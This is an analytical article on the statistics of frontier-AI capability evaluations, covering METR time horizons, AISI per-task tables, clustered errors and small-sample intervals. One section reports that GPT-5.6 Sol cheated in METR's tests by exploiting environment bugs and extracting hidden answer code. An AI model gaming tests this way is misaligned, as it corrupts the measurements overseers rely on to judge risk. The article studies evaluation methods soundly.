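Developers' cards rarely give per-task outcomes or explain their error bars, but some outside testers publish both. The research nonprofit METR keeps a running record of model results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with links to the raw data and analysis code. Two government bodies, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), published some per-task results in November 2024 from their pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The US institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the UK institute is now the UK AI Security Institute.

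The table covers the same questions for METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite and the capability tests in the joint report by US AISI and UK AISI.

| Test | Tasks | Attempts per task | How the evaluator combined attempts | Per-task outcomes | Error bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Time Horizon 1.1 | 228, in 79 families | 6 | fitted success curve | every attempt, in a data file | 95% interval |
| US AISI, Cybench (cyber) | 40 | 10 | pass@1 and pass@10 | success rate for each task | one standard error across tasks |
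| US AISI, MLAgentBench (AI research) | 9 | 5 | mean and best of 5 | mean and spread for each task | one standard error across tasks |
| US AISI, LAB-Bench (biology) | 1,166 questions in 5 sets | not stated | share correct in each set | no | one standard error across questions |
| UK AISI, cyber | 47 | 10 | pass@10 | a few named tasks | one standard error across tasks |
| UK AISI, software and reasoning | 14 families | varies | pass@1, averaged over families | rate and sample count for each family | one standard error |

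Specialist testing firms' results often appear only in a developer's card, as Irregular's did for GPT-6 Astra. Irregular reported that the model solved nine of ten challenges at least once and that 59% of attempts succeeded on average. If every challenge had the same number of attempts, the success rate on those nine was about 66%. The rate on each individual challenge can't be calculated from these two figures.

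### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's headline figure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task that a model would have a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It describes how difficult the tasks are, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes to finish a two-hour task. METR uses the figure to judge some dangerous capabilities. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a horizon between 75 and 350 minutes as part of its case that the model posed little risk of automating AI research or replicating itself outside human control.

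*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks: 66 single steps that take a person at most 30 seconds, 97 software tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours, and seven eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

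METR measures how long a task takes by paying software engineers and other specialists to attempt it under the same conditions as the model. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. It uses an expert's estimate where it has no reliable measurement.

The model attempts each task several times, about eight in the original work and six now. METR marks every attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks that produce a graded result, such as how much faster a program runs, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance.

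Many tasks are similar, and a model that can do one can often do the others. METR therefore groups related tasks into families and weights each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of nine tasks has a total weight of three, the same as three unrelated tasks. Its weight would be nine if every task counted equally and one if every family did.

METR next fits a curve for the chance of success, p, on a task that takes a human time t:

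p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here h is the model's 50% horizon and β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero, so p is 50%. METR fits h and β to the recorded successes and failures. Kwa and colleagues found that a model's 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. A model with a two-hour 50% horizon would then complete about 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

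The interval comes from a bootstrap, a method that estimates how much a result would change with new data by repeatedly resampling the data at hand. For Time Horizon 1.1 this works as follows:

1. Draw 79 families at random from the 79 in the suite, putting each one back after drawing it. Some families appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks in the same way.
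3. Within each task drawn, draw attempts in the same way.
4. Fit the curve to the resulting data and note the horizon.

Kwa and colleagues took 10,000 such samples. The middle 95% of the results form a 95% interval.

This procedure doesn't treat six attempts at one task as six independent pieces of evidence. The distinction matters for GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours in METR's tracker. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest. The intraclass correlation in that range is therefore about two thirds or higher, so six attempts at a task are worth at most 1.4 independent ones.

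Two models can differ in capability even when their intervals overlap. The errors in their horizons are strongly correlated, because an unusually hard set of tasks would lower all models' horizons together. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend over time than in any one model's horizon. The proper way to compare two models is to calculate the difference between their horizons in each bootstrap sample, which METR's data make possible.

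### Too few long tasks

In January 2026 METR estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. On the older suite the estimate had been 289 minutes, with an interval from 110 to 1,268. The extra long tasks brought the upper limit down from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. (METR corrected an error in its curve fitting in March, so its later figures differ from these.)

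Claude Mythos Preview was too capable for even the larger suite to measure reliably. METR estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and added a notice to the tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The interval is so wide because only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer. Random samples of 228 tasks, drawn with replacement, would include those five tasks five times in total on average, but about one sample in eight would include them twice or less. The upper end of the curve therefore depends heavily on which few long tasks are in the sample, and running the same five tasks another hundred times would hardly narrow the interval.

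The bootstrap also treats the human times as exact. METR had measured times for only five of the suite's 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the other 26. If the estimates for long tasks are typically too high, the horizons of the strongest models are too high as well, and the intervals do not account for this error.

METR released a further update in November 2026 that adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these tasks, models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers judge the designs. The staff considered none of them useful. Longer tasks address the shortage at the top of the old suite, but relying on researchers' judgment adds another source of error, since two judges may disagree. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026)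 titled the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the rest of the title describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard set-up. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon under three rules for handling such attempts.

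| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR marks each attempt as a success or a failure before running the bootstrap. The bootstrap shows how the horizon would vary with other tasks and attempts marked under the same rule, so changing the rule changes the data that go into all 10,000 samples. With many more tasks, the interval around each estimate would shrink, but the three estimates would still differ. METR could combine them into one range by giving each rule a probability, but it would have to choose those probabilities by judgment, since more testing of the same kind would not provide them.

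Each rule measures something slightly different. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieves without cheating, but it understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly. Counting cheating as success overstates the model's skill at the intended work, although breaking out of a test environment is itself a worrying skill. Discarding attempts that involved cheating assumes that the remaining ones are representative, which is doubtful if the model cheats mostly on hard tasks. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several long tasks, which is why the upper limit of that interval is equivalent to more than five years of full-time work.

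If the aim is to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, the cautious choice is to count cheating as success, much as OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers in its biology tests. METR's usual rule is less cautious, but METR doesn't rely on it here and says that none of the three figures is a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research.

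Publishing all three results was much better than publishing 11.3 hours alone. The summary would be easier to assess if it also showed how many attempts METR flagged as cheating and on which tasks. Readers could then see whether the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours came from a few long tasks or many tasks of all lengths.

### What outsiders can recompute

METR's public data for Time Horizon 1.1 record each attempt separately, with the model, the task, the outcome and the human time. Readers can use them to calculate the success rate on every task, the horizon at any level of reliability, pass@k for up to about six attempts, and the correlation between attempts at the same task. They can also change METR's weighting of related tasks and see how much the results change.

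In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, did a reanalysis of this kind on 228 tasks and 26 models. They questioned METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person takes to do it. They replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve, shared by all models, and found that tasks taking a person two minutes are almost as hard for AI systems as tasks taking 30 minutes. Above and below that range, difficulty rises roughly as METR assumed. A model whose horizon goes from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as tenfold improvements.

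To test whether the flexible curve was better, Nguyen and Fithian split the task families into five groups, fitted each version to four of them and predicted the results in the fifth. Their estimates did better than a variant of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy, mainly because they improved for models with horizons between two and 15 minutes. For some of those models, the new horizon fell outside METR's 95% interval. METR's bootstrap fits a curve of the same shape to every sample, so the interval cannot account for the possibility that the shape is wrong. However, the models in that range are fairly old, and the finding matters less for the horizons of several hours that current risk assessments depend on.

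Nguyen and Fithian also measured how often a model gets the same result on every attempt at a task. If attempts were independent and METR's type of curve gave the right success rate for each task, this would happen on about 60% of tasks. It actually happened on 83%, partly because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

This reanalysis didn't require METR to publish its tasks, some of which it keeps private. A developer running dangerous-capability tests could likewise release a row of results for each attempt at "task 17" without revealing what the task is. But outsiders can't check whether a private task is broken or whether its scoring is fair.

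### A per-task table from 2024

For the joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI gave the upgraded model and three others ten attempts at each of the 40 tasks in Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges from four hacking competitions. A single page of the report lists the share of successful attempts for every model and task, along with the fastest human team's time.

The upgraded Sonnet solved eight tasks on all ten attempts and failed all ten attempts on 27. On the other five, its success rates were 90%, 70%, 40%, 40% and 20%. Its average success rate was 26.5% at pass@1, with a standard error of 6.6 percentage points, and 32.5% at pass@10. US AISI calculated the standard error from the 40 task averages, as Miller recommends. Treating the 400 attempts as independent would give 2.2 points, a third of the correct value.

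The intraclass correlation from these results is about 0.87, which gives an effective sample size of about 45. One attempt at each task would have given 40, so the other 360 attempts added about five. They were still useful, because they separated the tasks the model solved every time from those it solved only sometimes.

The table also shows that none of the four models solved any of the 16 tasks that took the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. Two models with the same average score could differ widely in the hardest tasks they can solve, and that difference would matter to an attacker.

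Per-task results are most useful for comparing two models. The upgraded Sonnet averaged 26.5% and GPT-4o averaged 19.0%. If the two averages are treated as independent, their published standard errors give the 7.5-point gap a standard error of about 8.5 points, so it could easily be chance. But both models attempted the same 40 tasks, so a reader can subtract one model's success rate from the other's on each task and calculate the standard error from those differences. This gives 3.4 points, which makes the gap more than twice its standard error. Sonnet did better on ten tasks, worse on one, and tied on the rest. A similar comparison between the upgraded and older versions of Sonnet gives a gap of 1.3 points and a standard error of 1.5, which supports US AISI's conclusion that the upgrade made no measurable difference on this test.

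Per-task results can also expose mistakes. On MLAgentBench, where models try to improve machine-learning programs, the report's summary gives 48% for the best comparison model, but that model's nine task scores average 46%. The report also labels the ± figures for each task as standard errors in the text but as standard deviations in the caption. With five attempts per task, a standard deviation is about 2.2 times the standard error, so the label affects how far a reader should trust each score. Neither mistake changes the conclusions, but a reader could not have found the first one without the table.

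UK AISI reported its own cyber tests in less detail. It gave pass@10 by difficulty level for 47 tasks, 32 of them private. At the "cybersecurity apprentice" level, the upgraded Sonnet scored 36% and the older version 29%. That level had only 14 tasks, so the difference was one task (five solved versus four). UK AISI named a few tasks that particular models passed or failed but gave no full list. It has since added expert-level tasks and simulated networks to its cyber tests.

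For software and reasoning, UK AISI published the success rate and number of samples for each family of tasks. Its overall scores weight every family equally, so a family with 20 samples counts as much as one with 1,000. The upgraded Sonnet scores 66% for software engineering with this weighting and would score 70% if every sample counted equally. Either weighting is defensible, and readers can calculate both scores from the published figures. UK AISI also admits that it did not attempt some tasks the intended number of times and may have recorded some technical faults as failures by the model, and developers' cards seldom include such admissions.

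The 2024 report shows that a government tester can publish results at this level of detail before a model's release. It was published before the US institute became CAISI, so it is not evidence that CAISI does the same today. Cybench results were also easy to publish in detail because the challenges were already public. UK AISI also tested the model's biological capabilities but published none of those findings.

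### What access agreements limit

These evaluators report more than OpenAI and Anthropic do in their recent cards, which contain nothing as complete as METR's attempt data or US AISI's Cybench table. However, outside reports cover fewer tests and models, and METR's suite provides little evidence about biological weapons.

METR's coverage is also selective. It publishes a model's horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate "that we can stand behind". Its tracker lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without one. A model may be missing because METR has limited staff and gave it lower priority, or because it was difficult to measure. The published horizons may therefore look more orderly than the full set of results would.

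Evaluators who test a model before its release depend on its developer for access. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR believed they would check only for confidential material, and it says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max carries the same notice about the agreement and OpenAI's approval.

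The agreement on GPT-5.6 Sol allowed METR to publish the parts of its evaluation that relied only on information that had since become public. The restrictions affect supporting evidence more, such as the model's private reasoning, incidents inside the company and the developer's answers to METR's questions. When the horizon measurement failed, METR's conclusion relied more on this supporting evidence, which readers are less able to check.

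A later agreement with Anthropic let METR be more open about what it had to leave out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR was also free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They still cannot judge how well the missing evidence supports the conclusions, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

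## What uncertainty does a published error bar cover?

Suppose a developer reports that a model scored 50% ± 8. The 8 could be one standard error, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 34% to 66%. It could be half the width of a 95% interval, which would then run from 42% to 58%. Or it could be the standard deviation of the scores from several runs of the whole suite. With five runs, the standard error of their average would be 3.6 points, but this covers only how the score varies when the model repeats the same tasks.

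Evaluators use different conventions for error bars. METR prints 95% intervals, while US AISI and UK AISI printed one standard error in their joint report. A reader who knows the number of tasks can sometimes work out which convention a developer used. For example, with one attempt per task and a score of 50%, an error bar of ±8 points implies about 39 tasks if it shows one standard error, or about 150 if it shows a 95% interval.

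### The same tasks again, or other tasks of the same kind

Even a clearly labelled interval can refer to either of two kinds of error. Fixed-suite error is how much the score would change if the model attempted the same tasks again. Task-population error is how much it would change on other tasks of the same kind. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction for agents that operate a computer through its screen, separating how reliably an agent solves one problem from how well it copes across problems.

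US AISI published a standard error of 6.6 points for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on Cybench, which is a task-population error. The fixed-suite standard error, calculated from the published success rates, is only 0.8 points. It is much smaller because all ten attempts had the same result on 35 of the 40 tasks, so repeating the whole test would give almost the same score.

The right error bar depends on the claim. Anthropic's lower level of concern for DNA screening evasion refers to ten specific pathogens, so fixed-suite error applies. Most arguments that a model lacks a dangerous capability need the task-population error, because an attacker will not pick targets from the developer's test set.

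### Miller's two sources of variance

Miller supposes that the questions in a suite are a random sample from an infinite population of questions that nobody has seen. He wants to estimate the model's average score over that population, and he writes the score on question i as

s_i = x_i + ε_i

Here x_i is the score the model would average on that question over endless attempts, and ε_i is the luck of a single attempt, which averages zero. With n questions and one attempt at each, the two parts add up:

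variance of the suite's score = (Var(x) + E[σ_i²]) / n

Var(x) and E[σ_i²] are the between-task and within-task variances, B and W, behind the effective sample size formula. With K attempts at each question, only the second part shrinks:

variance of the suite's score = (Var(x) + E[σ_i²]/K) / n

Without Var(x), this becomes the variance for a fixed suite, since the choice of questions no longer involves chance.

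A developer who pools all nK attempts as if they were independent is using yet another formula, (Var(x) + E[σ_i²]) / (nK). For the task population this is too small, because it divides Var(x) by nK although the model has met only n questions. For the fixed suite it is too large, because Var(x) should not be there at all. So when a model makes several attempts per task and tasks differ in difficulty, the pooled standard error is wrong for both purposes. For the invented suite of 20 tasks, with ten attempts at each and a score of 30%, the standard errors in percentage points are:

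| Intraclass correlation | Same tasks again | Pooled attempts | Other tasks of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (case A) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 7.6 |
| 1 (case B) | 0 | 3.2 | 10.2 |

A tester can compute the last column as the standard error across the task averages, without estimating the two parts separately. Miller advises making more attempts until E[σ_i²]/K is well below Var(x), after which further attempts hardly help. When a model answers multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, a tester can remove luck entirely by using the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, but few dangerous-capability tests are that simple.

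Miller advises against trying to remove luck by lowering the model's "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from zero to one across the questions. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated attempts can no longer reduce the error.

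The weak point in this approach is the assumption that tasks are a random sample from a population. Experts write dangerous-capability tasks one at a time. The population is perhaps best understood as the tasks the same experts would have written if they had continued, which is a narrower class than the problems an attacker faces. D'Oro and colleagues avoid the assumption for part of their data. They treat the apps in their benchmark as fixed, because they chose them deliberately, and resample only within each app. METR resamples whole families of tasks. Both methods account for the grouping of the data, but only METR's interval covers uncertainty from the choice of groups.

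### Tasks that come in groups

Miller's basic formula also assumes that the questions are independent of each other. A reading test that asks 16 questions about one passage breaks this assumption, because a model that misreads the passage may get many of them wrong. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which social scientists developed for data of this kind:

SE_clustered² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

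The sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions in the same group, or cluster, and s̄ is the average score. If the answers in a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. If the answers are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

Miller calculated both errors for Anthropic models on three suites. The clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test, and 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. On MGSM, which has the same school maths problems in several languages, the ratio was 1.88. He suggests that authors print the number of clusters beside the number of questions, with the standard error in parentheses. His example uses invented models and scores:

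| Suite | Questions | Clusters | "Galleon" | "Dreadnought" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 87.1 (0.8) | 83.1 (0.9) |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 91.5% (0.5%) | 82.9% (0.7%) |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 75.3% (1.6%) | 78.0% (1.5%) |

The square of each ratio is a design effect, so DROP's 9,622 questions carried about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H about three, which partly explains why their design effects differ. The table would be a clear improvement on most developers' cards, but a cyber suite with five or ten attempts per task would need an added column for attempts per question.

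Clustering could matter for one result in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 48.44% on TroubleshootingBench, 12 points above the threshold of 36.4%. The test has 156 questions about 52 laboratory protocols. If the questions are independent, the standard error is at most 4.0 points and the score is at least three standard errors above the threshold. If Astra gets either all or none of the questions about each protocol right, the standard error could be as high as 6.9 points, and a 95% interval would then include the threshold. The actual standard error is probably between these two extremes, but OpenAI would need to publish a clustered error or the results for each protocol to show where.

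*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of ignoring clusters. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a set of maths problems in which each template produces many variants. The score's standard deviation across draws was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The usual interval, which treats problems as independent, stayed about 13.5 points wide in both cases, so the share of intervals containing the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

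A clustered method needs enough clusters to work. With ten templates, resampling whole templates gave intervals that covered the true score 85% of the time. Qiu also tested resampling whole repositories on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. Coverage was 53% with 40 tasks from two repositories, and zero with a single repository, because there were no others to draw from.

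Qiu's alternative is to estimate the correlation between problems from the same source using earlier results, then multiply the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For ten templates with ten variants each, this makes the interval about 2.8 times as wide and brings coverage close to 95% for pass@1, but coverage for pass@16 reached only 76%. Developers often have the earlier results this method requires because they run the same suites on one model after another. However, the correlation depends on the model as well as the suite, and Qiu does not claim that an estimate from one model will suit every other.

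### The error on a difference

Readers often care less about one score than about whether a new model is more capable than the last. Miller recommends publishing the difference between two models with its own standard error, a 95% interval and the correlation between their scores on each question. The correlation, ρ, is useful because it connects the separate errors to the error on the difference:

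SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B)

If a report gives the correlation between two models' per-task scores, a reader can make a paired comparison without seeing the per-task outcomes. On VCT, for example, Opus 5 scored 3 points more than Mythos 5. If the two scores have standard errors of 2.77 and 2.74 points (322 questions, one attempt at each), the standard error of the difference is 3.9 points at a correlation of zero and 2.8 at a correlation of 0.5. The lead could be chance at either correlation, but at 0.9 it would be more than twice its standard error.

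Miller also shows how to calculate in advance how large a difference a test can detect. In his example, the two models' scores correlate at 0.5 and luck plays no part. A suite then needs about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Under the same assumptions, a suite of 41 tasks could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more. Most dangerous-capability suites are closer to 41 tasks than to 969, so "no significant difference from the previous model" is often a weak finding.

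### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, published official names for the two targets. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" as performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. The report compares ways of estimating both, using 22 models and three public benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning problems) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages).

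The simplest method is to divide the standard deviation of the results by √n. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, this gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy. It is too wide because, in Miller's formula, the variance of the results includes Var(x), the variation in difficulty between questions, which is irrelevant if the questions are fixed. If difficulty is spread evenly, the simple interval is about 22% wider than benchmark accuracy requires when the model makes one attempt per question, and 2.4 times the required width when the tester averages ten attempts per question. With only one attempt per question, a tester can't calculate the narrower interval directly, because a failure could mean either a hard question or an unlucky attempt.

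Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy have different intervals, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. A developer may therefore have good evidence that a new model is more accurate than an old one on a particular benchmark, but not that it is better at the kind of work the benchmark tests.

Keller and colleagues also test a third method, the generalized linear mixed model, which analyses the results of all the AI models together. In its simplest form, the chance p that model m answers question i correctly follows

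log(p / (1 − p)) = a_m + b_i

Here a_m is the model's ability and b_i is how easy the question is. The method assumes the b_i follow a bell curve and estimates the width of that curve from the data. Every AI model attempts the same questions, so the combined results give more information about each question than one model's results would. In NIST's tests, the method gave scores similar to those from the simpler methods, and narrower intervals for generalized accuracy.

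The extra precision depends on further assumptions. Difficulty might not follow a bell curve, and a question that is hard for one AI model might be easy for another, which the simplest form does not allow. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data. Such checks are realistic with 22 models and a few hundred questions, but a developer with ten tasks and three models would have little chance of noticing a bad fit. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of METR's horizons illustrates the risk, since some of the new estimates fell outside intervals that METR had built on a different curve. NIST's three benchmarks are also general, so the gain in precision on a biology or cyber suite is still unknown.

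Mixed models can also separate the variance between questions from the variance within each question. The tested models averaged about 83% on each of two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables of data and one with questions about whether an argument is logically valid. Their scores on the table problems varied less within each question but more between questions. The table problems are therefore closer to case B and the logic questions closer to case A, but the two would look the same in a report that gave only the averages.

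### Suites with only a few tasks

The rule of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Miller considers this approximation good enough for any evaluation with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) reply in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that specialised suites are often too small for the approximation, and that the resulting error bars are usually too narrow.

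They tested this by simulation, drawing 100 true success rates uniformly between zero and one. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) and checked how often each type of interval contained the true rate. The 95% interval from the central limit theorem contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Because the true rates were drawn uniformly, every number of successes from none to all is equally likely, so we can calculate exactly how often this interval should contain the true rate on average. The result is about 77% for ten questions and 50% for three.

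Much of the failure comes from perfect scores and zeros. The formula p(1−p)/n gives a standard error of zero when a model solves every task or none, so the interval shrinks to a point. A score close to 0% or 100% can also produce an interval that extends into impossible values. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives for a single score. One is the Wilson interval, which uses the variance expected at each possible true rate instead of the variance at the observed rate p. For n independent results and z = 1.96, its centre and half-width are:

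centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)

The other is a Bayesian interval. It starts by treating every success rate as equally plausible, updates this with the observed successes and failures, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting distribution. The two usually give similar ranges. The next table applies the Wilson interval to three of Astra's results, treating the tasks as independent.

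| Result | Central limit theorem | Wilson |
|---|---|---|
| Research debugging, 32 of 41 solved | 65% to 91% | 63% to 88% |
| Irregular's attack scenarios, 9 of 10 solved at least once | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% |
| ExploitBench, 41 of 41 with the best of five attempts pooled | 100% to 100% | 91% to 100% |

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses Wilson intervals because many of its reported rates are close to zero, where the usual interval would imply certainty "simply because no events were observed". This case matters most for arguments that a model lacks a capability, and exact bounds are available for it.

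Later simulations support the criticism of the usual interval, but they don't always support the same replacement. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the Wilson interval's coverage can fall to 89%, as it does with 11 results and a true rate of 95%. It favors the Agresti–Coull interval, whose coverage never fell below 92.5%. That interval in effect adds about two successes and two failures before applying the usual formula. The Clopper–Pearson interval is wider, but its coverage is almost always at least 95%, and that conservatism may suit a safety argument.

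Bootstrap intervals do badly in small suites too, according to Bowyer and colleagues and to Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026). Arawjo also finds that a Bayesian method designed for small samples, which compares two models on the same pass-or-fail questions, gets worse beyond about 125 questions. Arawjo's software gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items, which would exclude Anthropic's ten pathogens and nine CyScenarioBench challenges.

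Bowyer and colleagues accept that the central limit theorem usually works when its assumptions hold, and they deliberately do not name a number of questions that is always enough. Their disagreement with Miller, who was writing about large suites, is therefore narrower than their title suggests. They also discuss the objection that a Bayesian interval depends on its starting assumption. When they generated data that did not match that assumption, the Bayesian intervals for a single score were too wide in small samples, but the problem shrank with more questions.

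For scores away from 0% and 100%, the choice of formula matters less than the choice between counting attempts and counting tasks. In case B, a Wilson interval based on 60 successes in 200 attempts runs from 24% to 37%. Based on six solved tasks out of 20, it runs from 15% to 52%. In *evalci*, a software package for analysing evaluations, Chandrahas (2026) warns that the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson formulas assume independent results. The package resamples whole tasks when a model has attempted each one several times. In a simulation with clustered questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

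Methods for calculating error bars are less settled for pass@k. Bowyer and colleagues suggest a multilevel Bayesian model but are unsure how to build a conventional interval. Qiu's correction fell well short at pass@16. A developer that reports only pass@k is therefore using a measure whose error bar is hard to calculate well.

### Errors that more tasks cannot reduce

All of these intervals describe chance in the selection of tasks or the outcome of attempts. They don't cover errors that push every attempt in the same direction. If a model scores 30% because of a poor prompt or a short time limit, and would score 60% with a better set-up, a larger suite gives a narrower interval around 30%. Testers can check for this by trying several set-ups, as Anthropic did on ExploitBench, but a determined attacker may still find a better one.

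Grading errors have a similar effect. Suppose a grader rejects 10% of correct solutions and accepts 5% of incorrect ones. A model that solves half the tasks will score 47.5% on average, however many tasks the suite contains. Many testers now use a language model as the grader and check that it usually agrees with human experts. Arawjo finds that this check does little to prevent false findings when researchers compare conditions. For many measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest when the agreement counted as "almost perfect".

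The error bar can include part of this error if humans regrade a random sample. For example, an automatic grader might pass 60% of 1,000 answers. Experts then regrade 100 of them and pass 50, where the grader had passed 60. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which in its basic form subtracts the ten-point excess to give an estimate of 50%. Its interval also includes the uncertainty from regrading only 100 answers. The correction relies on the experts' judgment, so any mistakes they make remain in the estimate.

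Even a perfectly graded suite may fail to represent the threat. D'Oro and colleagues recorded a leading model's successful attempts on OSWorld, a test of computer use, and wrote a script that repeated the same clicks and keystrokes regardless of what was on the screen. The script scored 71.1% and the model 70.6%. On their own benchmark, which changes the data and layout between attempts, the model scored 45.7% and the script 6.9%. A narrow interval around the script's OSWorld score would have been statistically correct, even though the script had no ability to use a computer. Cyber suites built from published vulnerabilities carry a related risk. Astra, for example, exploited a known flaw that it recalled instead of the one it had been given. In biology, no error bar on a set of virology questions can cover the gap between written answers and laboratory work.

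## Can a reader recover the effective sample size?

A result from N tasks with K attempts at each has an effective sample size of NK / (1 + (K−1)r), where r is the correlation between attempts at the same task. Developers almost never publish r, but readers can sometimes work it out from other figures. When they can't, they can often still narrow the effective sample size to a range.

| What the developer or evaluator publishes | What a reader can recover |
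|---|---|
| Numbers of tasks and attempts only | a range, from N to NK |
| A standard error across tasks | the effective sample size |
| pass@1 and pass@2 | r, and from it the effective sample size |
| Per-task outcomes | both, and how uncertain r is |
| Results on a single task | nothing about other tasks |

These methods assume that the tasks are not related to each other. If they are, the true effective sample size is smaller.

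### Task and attempt counts alone

If r is not negative, the effective sample size is between N and NK. Suppose a developer reports that a model succeeded in 89% of attempts on 35 Cybench challenges, with 30 attempts at each. The effective sample size could be anything from 35 to 1,050. The standard error would be 5.3 points if it were 35 and 1.0 point if it were 1,050, so the 95% interval could be as wide as 79% to 99% or as narrow as 87% to 91%.

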